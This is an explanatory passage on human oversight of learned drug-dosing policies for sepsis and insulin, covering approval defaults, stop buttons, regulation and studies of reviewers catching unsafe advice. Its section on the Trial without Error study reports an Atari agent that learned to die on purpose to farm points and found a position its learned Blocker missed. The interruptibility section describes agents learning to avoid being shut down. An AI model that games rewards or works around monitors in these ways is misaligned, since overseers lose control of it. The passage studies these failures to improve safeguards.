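Advice and approval have the same default but require different amounts of work. With advice, the doctor has to write an order to follow it. With approval, the doctor can accept the dose with one tap, while rejecting it may require a typed reason and a new order. That difference alone could make a tired doctor accept more doses.

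The choice between requiring approval and acting automatically unless a reviewer objects depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose a system proposes 100 dose changes, of which 95 would help and 5 would harm, and no reviewer is available for one in ten. If reviewers always judge correctly when they are present, requiring approval delays 9.5 helpful changes on average, and acting automatically lets 0.5 harmful ones through. Approval is then the better default only if a harmful change does more than 19 times as much damage as delaying a helpful one.

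One system can require different levels of human review for different doses. Zhao argues that more immediate and less reversible actions should require more evidence. Staff can quickly undo a change in norepinephrine but cannot take back half a litre of fluid. A hospital might therefore let the system make small norepinephrine adjustments by itself and require approval for every large fluid dose.

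### How long the person has

A stop button prevents harm only if the whole response finishes before the harm occurs. Suppose a mistaken increase in norepinephrine raises a patient's blood pressure to a dangerous level in five minutes. The alarm sounds after one minute, the nurse reaches the bed three minutes later and needs 30 seconds to stop the infusion, and the drug takes two more minutes to wear off. The response takes six and a half minutes, which is a minute and a half too long, even though everyone did their job. The designers could require approval for large increases, or make the system raise the dose in smaller steps so that a mistake takes longer to become dangerous.

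A recommendation should expire if no one responds to it in time, because a dose based on the noon blood pressure may be wrong by one o'clock. The screen should also show how old the measurements are.

### After a rejection

Rejecting a dose leaves the patient on the old prescription, which may be worse. If the woman with pneumonia has a blood pressure of 50 and her doctor rejects a norepinephrine dose of 0.27 as too high, she stays on none. After a rejection, the system should prompt the doctor to enter the dose they want instead.

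At the next step, the policy will probably recommend the same dose again, because little in her chart has changed. A doctor could face the same proposal every hour all night. The designers can make a rejection last for a set period, but they also need conditions that end it early, such as a fall in pressure below 55. After an emergency stop, the system is safer if it stays off until a person restarts it.

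### Who can change a limit

The sepsis rule against high vasopressor doses at a pressure above 95 is wrong for some patients with a brain haemorrhage. The doctor at the bedside needs to be able to make an exception for one patient, with a recorded reason and an expiry time. Only the clinicians and engineers who agreed on the hazards should change the threshold for everyone, and they should repeat their tests afterwards.

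Tightening a limit is usually less risky than loosening it, so a nurse might be able to lower the maximum dose alone but need a second person to raise it. A minimum dose would need the opposite rule, because lowering it loosens the limit. Retraining should not change these limits, which is a reason to store them outside the policy.

### Offering several doses

Several doses can score almost equally on a reward based on survival, even when side effects or the patient's wishes clearly favour one of them. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) therefore presents a way to learn a *set-valued policy*, which lists all the doses that are nearly as good as the best so that the clinician can choose among them.

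An obvious rule would list every dose worth at least 95% of the best one. But those values assume that everyone picks the best dose from then on. If the only reward comes at the end and clinicians choose the worst listed dose at each of 18 steps, the losses can multiply to 0.95¹⁸, which leaves only about 40% of the achievable value. Tang and colleagues instead use

π(s) = {a : Q_π(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ) × V*(s)}

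Here V* is the value of the best possible policy, and ζ is the share of it that the team is willing to lose. Q_π(s, a) is the value of taking action *a* now if the person picks the worst listed action at every later step. If the best dose is worth 60 and ζ is 0.05, the threshold is 57. A dose worth 58 with the best later choices but 56 with the worst listed ones stays off the list.

Tang and colleagues prove that this rule keeps the loss within ζ if no reward is negative and patients can never return to an earlier state. Their sepsis model breaks both conditions, because patients can leave and re-enter the 750 patient groups it takes from the AI Clinician, and a death counts as −100. If the best dose in a state is worth −40, the threshold is −38, and even the best dose fails it. The rule therefore gives no choice of doses for patients who are predicted to die, and the team used ordinary learning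 for those states. In simulated tasks with cycles, the method settled on a stable answer when ζ and the discount factor were small, but not always when either was large.

The team tested the method on 20,940 patients with sepsis. On a critical care doctor's advice, they replaced the AI Clinician's fluid levels with larger ones, the highest being more than two litres every four hours. With ζ at 0.05, half of the states had more than one recommended dose.

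| Policy | Estimated value, first method | Estimated value, second method |
|---|---|---|
| Best single dose | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| Set of doses, ζ = 0.05 | 84.3 | 89.7 |

The doctors' actual treatment scored 73.1. Tang and colleagues report an effective sample size of 2,801 out of 4,189 test patients, but they counted every usable record regardless of its weight. They had given the doses outside the recommended set a combined probability of 1%. If 24 doses split that 1% equally, each is about 2,400 times less likely than a single recommended dose, so a patient whose doctor chose one of them can be included in the 2,801 with very little weight.

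Healthier patients had more options on average. Tang and colleagues suggest that the choice of dose matters less when a patient is stable, but the rule also contributes to the pattern because it allows larger losses at higher values. It allows a loss of 4.5 points at a value of 90, but only half a point at a value of 10. The team intended this, because a loss that a healthy patient can withstand might be devastating for a sick one.

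The strangest result was that very high doses of both fluid and vasopressor often appeared nearly equivalent to no treatment. The team attributes this to patients being so ill that neither choice changed the outcome much. Confounding or sparse data could also make the two options look equivalent, so a doctor who is offered both needs to know how many similar patients received each.

### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

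*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested approval before action on agents learning to play video games. A person watched every frame and blocked any action that would have caused a catastrophe. The system then carried out a safe action instead and penalized the agent. After 4.5 hours, the researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then took over for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed.

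Two of the researchers did the watching, with the game slowed down for them. Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the team chose an outcome to forbid in each:

| Game | Forbidden outcome | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
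| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker stopped every catastrophe by agents it had not been trained on, including one that the team had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Road Runner was harder because the agent could gain from dying. A death at the right moment let it repeat Level 1, where it scored more points than on Level 2. An early Blocker prevented most deaths at first, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker did not detect the danger, probably because that position differed so much from its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to what it was without oversight.

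Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker. This cut the average death rate from one every 500 frames to one every 10,000, but did not eliminate deaths. A hospital that trains a filter on doctors' rejections could face the same problem, because a policy that keeps learning will tend to find any high-reward doses the filter misses.

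The researchers also tried penalties without blocking. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain, yet catastrophes never stopped. The Pong experiments suggest that this happens because an agent that seldom tries a forbidden action gradually forgets how bad it is. Even after the Pong agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing the forbidden action kept varying between one in a billion and 30%. Its attempts stopped completely only when the team turned off both its learning and its random choices. This is further evidence for keeping an action filter in place after a policy appears to have learned the rule.

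A person could prevent all three catastrophes at the last moment. Saunders and colleagues deliberately avoided cases where the decisive mistake came hundreds of frames earlier. Medicine has many cases like that, where blocking the next dose would be too late to save the patient.

The labour needed was

time per decision × decisions per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong this came to 0.8 seconds per decision × 166 decisions per forbidden attempt × 120 examples, or a little over four hours. The new agent tried forbidden actions often, which gave the Blocker plenty of examples. People would have to watch a safer policy for longer to train a Blocker. An agent that had already learned to avoid forbidden actions might try one only once in 100,000 decisions, and collecting the same 120 examples would take about 110 days.

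The action that replaces a blocked one also matters. In some games, a person chose the replacement in advance. In others, the agent had to pick again until the Blocker accepted an action, and the Blocker always let through the one it rated least dangerous, even if every option was bad. If the decision were about a patient, calling a doctor would be a better last resort than taking the least dangerous action.

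### What an override teaches the policy

Robotics researchers already use interventions as training data. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a method called RLIF, which treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward and does not require the person's correction to be nearly optimal. Another method, HIL-SERL, stores the corrections and trains on them as demonstrations.

Penalizing rejections or retraining on them could undermine a dosing policy. If the policy loses points for every rejection, it learns to recommend whatever doctors already do. If doctors who often leave very low blood pressure untreated also rejected the policy's advice to treat it, retraining on those rejections would remove good advice. A rejection is a useful label only if someone knows the reason for it. The dose may have been dangerous, the patient may have refused it, or the doctor may not have had time to read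 the explanation.

Logs can also make the policy look better than it is. As with the vasopressin protocol, doctors may depart from the advice for the sickest patients, so mortality would be higher in those cases even if following the advice would not have lowered it.

Once a system is in use, its recommendations also change the records, though less visibly. Suppose doctors used to give early norepinephrine to 30% of a certain group of patients, and the policy now recommends it for all of them. If doctors follow the recommendation for half of the remaining patients, the share rises to 65%. The extra cases provide information about what happens after the drug is given, but they do not show that more doctors independently judged it right. A later method that infers constraints from these records or copies common practice would treat the earlier policy's influence as clinical judgement.

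Zhao uses the term "joint policy" for a system together with the clinicians who accept, change, delay or ignore its advice. To evaluate a joint policy, a hospital has to record how the system presented its advice, how quickly staff responded and what they could override. It also has to log the recommended and delivered doses, the reason for any rejection, and the version of the policy and limits in force at the time.

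### Interruptions that do not distort learning

Some overrides should not affect what the policy learns. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. Carrying is the more important job, but it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. If the robot gets no reward on those occasions, the average reward for carrying is at most 0.5. The interruptions have then accidentally changed the task, and the robot learns to stay indoors.

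Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it ends up choosing as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether an agent does this depends on how it learns. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, update the value of an action towards these targets:

- Q-learning: r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, action actually taken next)

Suppose the best next action is worth 10, but half the time a person forces an action worth 0. With no immediate reward and no discount, Q-learning still values the current action at 10, because it uses the value of the best next action even when a person forces another. Sarsa averages the two and values the current action at 5. If another option is worth 7, the Sarsa agent will switch to it to avoid the interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by updating Sarsa with a next action drawn from the agent's own policy, even when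 a person has forced a different one.

The proofs depend on several assumptions:

- The reward correctly describes the task.
- An interruption replaces the agent's action for a while and does not change the reward.
- The number of states is finite, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. An attempted interruption must therefore sometimes fail, although the chance of failure can shrink towards zero.
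- Rewards stay within fixed bounds, and the learning steps shrink at a suitable rate.

The result also applies only to the long run, so an agent may still be biased after its first thousand interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether every algorithm can be repaired, and consider it doubtful for methods that search directly for a good policy.

No hospital can meet the fourth assumption, since it would have to keep trying every dose on every type of patient indefinitely. Q-learning from old records still has an advantage, because its target does not depend on what the doctor did next. But this helps only if the records contain the delivered dose. If a nurse stops the pump and the log still shows the recommended 0.135, the learned value of that dose will include the effects of giving no drug.

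Saunders and colleagues penalised the agent for every blocked action so that it would learn from interruptions. The two approaches suit different events. The policy should learn that a dose was wrong if a nurse pauses the infusion because the patient's blood pressure has shot up, but not if she pauses it to take the patient for a scan. A permanent action filter differs from both approaches because the policy has to plan within limits that will always apply.

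### When the patient holds the controls

In automated insulin delivery, the person receiving the drug controls the override. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, typically every five minutes, and a program adjusts an insulin pump. Most commercial systems use engineered control algorithms instead of reinforcement learning policies, but their designers face the same choices. The pump delivers background insulin automatically, while the user normally announces meals and confirms the dose for them, so one device combines automatic action with human approval.

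| Who decides | Typical controls |
|---|---|
| User, at any time | Pausing insulin, changing a meal dose, setting a higher glucose target for exercise, switching to manual mode |
| User and clinician, in the settings | Background rates, insulin per gram of carbohydrate, largest single meal dose |
| Manufacturer | Lowest target the program will accept, internal limits on automatic insulin |

Insulin keeps working for several hours after the pump delivers it, even if the user stops the pump. Suppose a user's glucose is 110 mg/dL, 1.5 units have yet to take effect, and each unit lowers her glucose by 40. Even if she stops the pump now, her glucose will fall to about 50, which is dangerously low, so she has to eat something. The screen should therefore show, next to the stop button, how much insulin is still active.

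Leaving the pump off is not safe either, because a person with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill after several hours without insulin. The safe state is therefore a modest dose, and systems commonly return to a preset background rate when a sensor fails.

A fixed limit on the pump cannot fully control what its user does. If it blocks a dose she thinks she needs, she can inject insulin with a pen. Unless she enters that injection, the program does not account for it and may add more insulin. A limit that is too strict can therefore lead users to override it without a record, which is more dangerous than a logged override.

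### What European and American rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, *Human Oversight*, requires that overseers of a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely on a machine too readily), and disregard, override or reverse its recommendations. They must also be able to interrupt the system so that it halts "in a safe state". For an insulin pump or a norepinephrine infusion, switching everything off would not be a safe state, so the designers have to define a safe fallback dose.

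*EU AI Act Human Oversight*, a guide to the law, adds that overseers must understand the system's capacities and limitations. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must ensure that they have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A nurse who needs a doctor's permission to press the stop button arguably lacks the authority that the article requires.

Article 14's wording has not changed since the EU adopted it, according to the annotated text *Article 14*, but the dates when it takes effect have. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A sepsis dosing system would normally belong to the second group as a medical device. As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind the system's maker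 or the hospital.

Three further provisions could affect such a system:

- One already on the market by the 2028 date has to comply only after a significant change in its design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
- The European Commission can limit requirements, including Article 14, where product law already gives equal protection. It has to specify these cases by 2 August 2027.
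- The 2026 regulation moved machinery to a list of products to which most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise the medical device rules and amend the AI Act's product lists too. If medical devices followed machinery, their oversight requirements would have to come from medical device law.

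In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in January. It is not binding and does not prescribe an override. It explains which software for health professionals falls outside the legal definition of a medical device, and therefore outside the FDA's oversight of devices. Software has to meet four criteria, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces in full. A sepsis dosing policy would probably fail at least one of them:

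| Criterion for software that is not a device | Sepsis dosing policy |
|---|---|
| Does not process medical images, signals or patterns | Fails if it analyses repeated monitor readings. The FDA counts hourly heart rate and oxygen readings as a pattern |
| Displays or analyses medical information | Met for single laboratory results and similar data, but not for patterns |
| Supports a professional's decision without directing it | A list of doses can meet this. A single dose generally does not, though the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met |
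| Lets the professional independently review the basis for the advice | Fails if the decision is time-critical |

A set-valued policy would therefore help with the third criterion but not the fourth. The FDA reasons that a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to check the basis for a recommendation. In its examples, software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood tests and suggests several intravenous fluids can fall outside the definition of a device, while software that raises an alarm for sepsis is a device. A program that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin is also a device, partly because its user is not a health professional.

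## Measuring whether reviewers catch unsafe recommendations

A test team can measure how often reviewing doctors override unsafe recommendations by planting known unsafe ones among ordinary ones and counting what the reviewers stop. The *hit rate* is the share of unsafe recommendations that reviewers stop, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of safe ones they stop. A hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate and one who tosses a coin averages 50%.

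The team should also ask for the reviewer's own dose before it reveals the advice. Suppose a doctor would give the woman with pneumonia 0.10 µg of norepinephrine per kg per minute, and the system recommends 0.50. The doctor rejects this and settles on 0.18. The log records a successful override, but the doctor has moved a fifth of the way towards the unsafe dose:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose) = 0.08 / 0.40 = 0.2

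The choice of planted cases largely determines how hard the test is. Most doctors will notice a tenfold overdose, but fewer may notice advice to leave a falling blood pressure alone for another four hours, so the set needs both. No planted dose may reach a patient. This can't happen in a simulator or on old records, but on a live ward the software would have to intercept any planted dose that the reviewer accepted.

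A team needs roughly 217 unsafe recommendations to measure a hit rate of about 83% to within five percentage points. If only 2% of recommendations were unsafe, reviewers would have to go through nearly 11,000 to see that many, so researchers usually make unsafe advice far more common in their studies than it would be on a ward.

### A simulated ward round

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports a test of this kind for sepsis. The researchers, who included some of the AI Clinician's developers, brought 38 intensive care doctors one at a time into a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a member of the team. Each doctor saw six patients, which made 228 trials, and each trial went as follows:

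1. The doctor examined the patient and read the chart.
2. The doctor chose doses of fluid and norepinephrine for the next hour, rated their own confidence and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion (or a second opinion, if they were senior themselves).
3. A screen displayed the recommended doses along with four kinds of explanation.
4. The doctor answered the same questions again.
5. The doctor said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically.

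The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of generating them with a policy. They told the doctors that the system had done well on old records but had not yet been tested prospectively. The unsafe recommendations were extreme overdoses or underdoses, similar to the four sepsis scenarios. One would have sharply raised the norepinephrine of a woman with infected, leaking heart valves. Another would have stopped it completely for a man who was already on 0.34. Each doctor got four safe and two unsafe recommendations, and the first was always safe, to build some trust in the system.

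| | Unsafe recommendations | Safe recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 76 | 152 |
| Doctor would stop it | 83% (95% interval 75–91%) | 29% (21–37%) |
| Doctor wants a second opinion after seeing it | 57% | 36% |

The doctors could clearly tell safe recommendations from unsafe ones. However, the intervals understate the uncertainty about how well they could do so, because the calculation treats all 76 unsafe trials as independent, although each doctor contributed two. If doctors who miss one unsafe dose tend to miss the other, the effective sample size is closer to 38 trials, and the interval for the hit rate widens to about 71–95%.

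The conditions also favoured the doctors, who had no time pressure, no other patients and only extreme errors to find. The researchers acknowledge that their definition of unsafe may inflate the hit rate. But the task was unfamiliar, because doctors rarely prescribe an exact hourly dose. They usually set a target for blood pressure and let the nurse adjust the drug.

The 29% rate at which doctors wanted to stop safe recommendations is harder to interpret. Sepsis has no agreed best dose, so a doctor can stop a safe recommendation because they prefer another safe dose. Before seeing any advice, the doctors chose widely different doses for the same patient. The rate was this high even though the researchers asked about disagreement and danger separately to try to distinguish them.

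### Senior help and a persuasive nurse

According to the study's abstract, doctors rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. These figures are not comparable, because only the 92% includes cases in which a doctor would have let the dose through but asked for a second opinion. The reasoning was that the colleague would probably have stopped the unsafe dose. Doctors wanted a second opinion after 36% of safe recommendations, so including those requests would raise the 29% to between 36% and 65%, depending on how often the same doctor both rejected the dose and asked for a second opinion.

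Many doctors would have asked for help anyway. They wanted a second opinion in 40% of trials before seeing any recommendation and in 57% after seeing an unsafe one. Unsafe advice did prompt more requests, but some of the increase came from doctors who were already unsure about the patient.

No senior doctor answered these requests. Senior participants stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations themselves and juniors stopped 79%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If a senior colleague caught 83% of the unsafe doses that a doctor passed on, the combined hit rate would be about 90%. That rate would also depend on a colleague being available. Juniors asked for help in 70% of trials and seniors in 28%, so a hospital that lets junior doctors use such a system alone at night would lose much of this safeguard.

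Colleagues can also make a reviewer worse. In one of each doctor's two unsafe trials, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind about whether to stop the dose. Thirty-six of the 38 doctors kept to their decision. The other two, both juniors, had wanted to stop the unsafe dose but then agreed to let it through. The paper gives a 95% interval of 87% to 103% for the share who kept to their decision. The upper end is impossible, because the formula used is unreliable near 100%. An exact calculation gives a range of about 1% to 18% for the share who would change their decision. A real nurse who knows the doctor might be more persuasive than a scripted one.

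The advice sometimes influenced even doctors who rejected it, which a test that records only whether the doctor pressed "stop" would miss. Across all trials, doctors changed at least one dose 46% of the time after seeing the recommendation. The average vasopressor dose shifted by 0.08 µg per kg per minute after unsafe advice and by only 0.01 after safe advice, mainly because the unsafe doses were much further from what the doctors had in mind. Relative to that distance, safe and unsafe advice shifted doses by similar amounts. The shift seemed to come mostly from doctors who also asked for help, which is reassuring if the help arrives.

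### When only 2% of the advice is unsafe

A third of the recommendations in the simulation were unsafe. A hospital would not run a system that bad, and the difference changes what a stop means. If p is the share of recommendations that are unsafe, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

share of stops that are warranted = p × H / (p × H + (1 − p) × F)

If 20 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, reviewers who performed as in the simulation would stop about 17 of the unsafe ones (83%) and about 284 of the 980 safe ones (29%), so only 5.5% of their stops would be warranted. The assumed 2% rate is close to the 1.9% of the retrained AI Clinician's recommendations that would have been unsafe by its developers' own rules.

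| Share of recommendations that are unsafe | Unsafe ones stopped, per 1,000 | Safe ones stopped, per 1,000 | Stops that are warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (as in the simulation) | 277 of 333 | 193 of 667 | 59% |
| 10% | 83 of 100 | 261 of 900 | 24% |
| 2% | 17 of 20 | 284 of 980 | 5.5% |
| 0.5% | 4 of 5 | 289 of 995 | 1.4% |

The review would still protect patients, since the share of unsafe doses among the recommendations that pass would fall from 2% to about 0.5%. But it would also stop 284 safe recommendations. If the policy's safe advice is no better than what the doctor would have done, these stops waste little but time. If it is better, patients lose the benefit in 29% of cases. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1.7% for half of all stops to be warranted.

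These calculations assume that reviewers behave the same way when unsafe advice is rare, which may not be true. In the simulation, a doctor saw two unsafe recommendations in under an hour. If 2% of recommendations were unsafe, a doctor who reviewed ten a shift would see an unsafe one every five shifts on average, and might come to expect the advice to be fine.

Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such tests, separates how well a reviewer can tell safe from unsafe from how readily the reviewer stops anything at all. It assumes that each recommendation gives the reviewer an impression of danger, that these impressions follow two bell curves of equal width for safe and unsafe advice, and that the reviewer stops whatever exceeds some threshold. The distance between the curves is

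d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on the bell curve. For the simulation, d′ = 0.95 − (−0.55) = 1.5. Now suppose that the same doctors, tired of stopping good advice, raise their threshold until they stop only 5% of safe recommendations. Then z(F) is −1.64, z(H) is 1.5 − 1.64 = −0.14, and the hit rate drops to about 44%. Among the 1,000 recommendations, they would stop 49 safe ones and about 9 of the 20 unsafe ones. Their stops would be more credible, with 15% warranted, but 11 unsafe doses would get through where 3 did before.

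The doctors in this example are as skilled as before but less suspicious. Alert fatigue could also make them worse at telling safe recommendations from unsafe ones. A test with many unsafe cases cannot reveal either change. A team can get closer to ward conditions by running part of the test over weeks, with perhaps one unsafe recommendation in twenty, and comparing the hit rate with that of the rest of the test.

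### Accepting part of a recommendation

Clinicians advised on two drugs have more choices than a reviewer with a stop button. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 24 intensive care clinicians thought aloud while making treatment decisions for four patients from recorded data. For each drug, they could start or increase it, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged. They made decisions for the first patient without advice and for the other three with advice from a version of the AI Clinician that the researchers had rebuilt on newer data from the same Boston hospital. The researchers picked moments when its advice differed from what doctors had most often done.

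| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision on their own assessment |
| Negotiate | 12 | Took up some parts, such as one drug, a dose or the timing, and rejected or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | Either followed the advice or overrode it |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of it every time |

Clinicians chose the same treatment as the system in about 42% of the 72 decisions they made with advice and 33% of the 24 they made without it. With so few decisions, the difference could easily be due to chance. Agreement is also a poor measure of influence, since clinicians matched the system in a third of the decisions where they had not seen its advice.

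Clinicians who accept only part of a policy's advice can end up giving a treatment that nobody has evaluated. In 36 of the decisions made with advice, the clinician departed from the choice that most senior doctors in the study had made without it. Only six of those 36 decisions fully matched the policy's recommendation, so the other 30 were combinations that neither the senior majority nor the policy had picked. Suppose the policy recommends a vasopressor *instead of* more fluid because the patient's lungs are filling up. A doctor who gives both has followed half the advice but still given the fluid it was meant to avoid. The log should therefore record the response to each drug separately, along with any delay.

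The clinicians' comments suggest that false alarms can come from judging recommendations against the guidelines. Eight clinicians expected the system to reproduce the guidelines, which call for fluid before vasopressors. One was advised to start a vasopressor for a patient who did not seem to have low blood pressure, and said, "I'm rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI." The advice may have been wrong, but a reviewer who follows the guidelines would stop it even if it were right.

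Eleven of the 24 also said they would gather more information at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs to see whether the blood pressure responds, or by doing an ultrasound scan. Reviewers can't do these checks in an on-screen test, so the test may underestimate how many unsafe recommendations they would catch on a ward.

### Do explanations help?

Developers often propose explanations as a safeguard, because a doctor who can see why the system recommends a dose should be better able to spot a bad recommendation. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, adding a chart of the measurements behind the advice raised clinicians' ratings of its usefulness by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, and of how much it boosted their confidence by 1.1 points, but they did not follow it more often. The chart explained why the model had put the patient in a particular group, which is only part of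 the reason for a dose. One clinician rejected the advice because low blood urea seemed a strange reason to give fluid.

In a larger experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) tested how advice affected the doses doctors prescribed. On a computer, 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed for 16 patients. Depending on the case, a doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the measurements that had most influenced them.

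| Extra information | Average shift in fluid (mL per hour) | Average shift in vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The shifts are relative to doctors who saw the same patients without advice, and only the shifts in the two AI groups were statistically significant. The explanation had no measurable additional effect. Doctors spent about 80 seconds on a case with or without it, and those who said they found the explanations useful followed the explained advice no more closely than the rest. Some commented that the measurements listed made little physiological sense.

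This experiment measured how much advice changed doctors' doses, but a shift of 90 mL an hour could be an improvement or a mistake. Because the team planted no unsafe doses, it could not calculate a hit rate. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of skin conditions in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice, compared with 83% in the sepsis simulation. Hit rates depend on the task and on how much the reviewer knows about it, so a hospital cannot use a rate measured in another field.

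In the simulated ward round, the doctors wore glasses that tracked their gaze. The equipment worked for 19 of the 38, and Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed their data in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*. Doctors fixed their gaze on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, but nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. The explanations averaged 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. Doctors also did not go back to the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice. They seem to have compared the recommended dose with the one they already had in mind, without trying to work out what had gone wrong.

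The explanations got about a quarter more attention when the advice was unsafe, but Nagendran and colleagues point out that 19 doctors were too few to establish a difference of that size. Even so, the results are not enough to conclude that doctors ignore explanations when they most need them. The explanations were also for a fictional system, so they could not reveal a fault in a real model. Because every doctor saw all four explanations in every trial, there is no way to tell from the study whether the hit rate would have been higher or lower than 83% without them.

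Doctors' opinions of the explanations were again a poor guide to their behavior. They rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 overall but gave only 1.4 to one kind, a display of the past patients who had most influenced the advice. Yet of the four kinds, doctors looked at that display the most relative to its size on the screen. A supplier's survey showing that users like an explanation is therefore weak evidence that it helps them catch errors.

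A direct test would show comparable reviewers the same planted recommendations with and without the explanation, then compare their hit and false-alarm rates. An explanation helps if it lowers the false-alarm rate without changing the hit rate. If it lowers both, it has only made the system more persuasive. None of these experiments included that comparison. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports a smaller study in which eight clinicians worked on the records of 40 patients without help, with recommended doses, and with doses plus explanations. The study measured accuracy against an expert panel's doses and found a slight improvement that was not statistically significant.

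### Expert reviews of insulin policies

Learned dosing has come closer to use in patients for insulin than for sepsis treatment. Doctors broadly agree on a target range for blood glucose, and they can see within hours whether a dose worked, so both the policy and its reviewers get faster feedback.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, built a system called RL-DITR from the records of 12,981 hospital patients. They trained its policy using a learned model of how patients' glucose responds to insulin. Part of the training moves the policy's doses closer to those doctors gave, to keep them within a familiar range.

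The team evaluated the system in stages. Three specialists set reference doses for 226 injections, without knowing which doses came from the system and which from doctors. The system's doses differed from the reference by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for those with four to seven years' experience and 0.95 for seniors. In another hospital's records, a panel of specialists preferred the system's plan to the treating doctor's about 64% of the time, and 66% when the panel repeated the comparison at least two weeks later.

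Doctors then judged 40 of the system's plans at the bedside. They repeated the review after working with the system for at least two weeks, and the share of plans they adopted rose to 77.5%. Wang and colleagues interpret this as growing trust. If the doctors judged the same 40 plans both times, as the description suggests, the advice had not improved. The doctors may have learned that their first objections were unfounded, or they may have got used to the system. The adoption rate cannot distinguish between these explanations, but including a few plans with deliberate errors in both rounds could have. If the doctors had adopted more of the good plans and still caught the bad ones, their trust would have been justified.

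Finally, 16 patients received the system's doses for up to five days, and a doctor could adopt or reject each plan. Doctors adopted 90.2% of the recommendations, and average glucose fell from about 200 to 155 mg/dL with no severe episodes of low glucose. The trial had no comparison group, though, and these patients would probably have improved under ordinary care too, because they had entered hospital to get their glucose under control and had standard meals and daily adjustments.

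Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, tested a policy called GLUCOSE without treating anyone. It recommends an insulin dose every hour for the first day after heart surgery. *Distributional* means that it learns the whole range of possible outcomes of a dose instead of only the average, which matters for a drug whose rare failures are dangerous. The human validation used 20 old cases, ten from each of two databases, and had three phases:

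- **Reference doses.** Two senior endocrinologists chose hourly doses. GLUCOSE differed from their average by 0.90 units in the first database and 1.90 in the second, while the doctors who had treated the patients differed by 1.97 and 2.24.
- **Other clinicians.** Six more clinicians dosed the same patients. Senior intensive care doctors came slightly closer to the reference than GLUCOSE, and juniors and nurse practitioners slightly less close, but none of these differences was statistically significant.
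- **Blind ratings.** Two further senior doctors rated every set of doses for safety, effectiveness and acceptability without knowing its source. GLUCOSE did as well as the senior intensive care doctors or better.

The clinicians who chose doses could see the patient's entire record, including the insulin given and the glucose levels that followed. GLUCOSE had only the information available up to each hour. Desman and colleagues consider this a demanding comparison because hindsight should make the clinicians' doses nearly ideal. But that hindsight is a drawback for measuring how well doctors would supervise GLUCOSE, because doctors at the bedside don't have later results.

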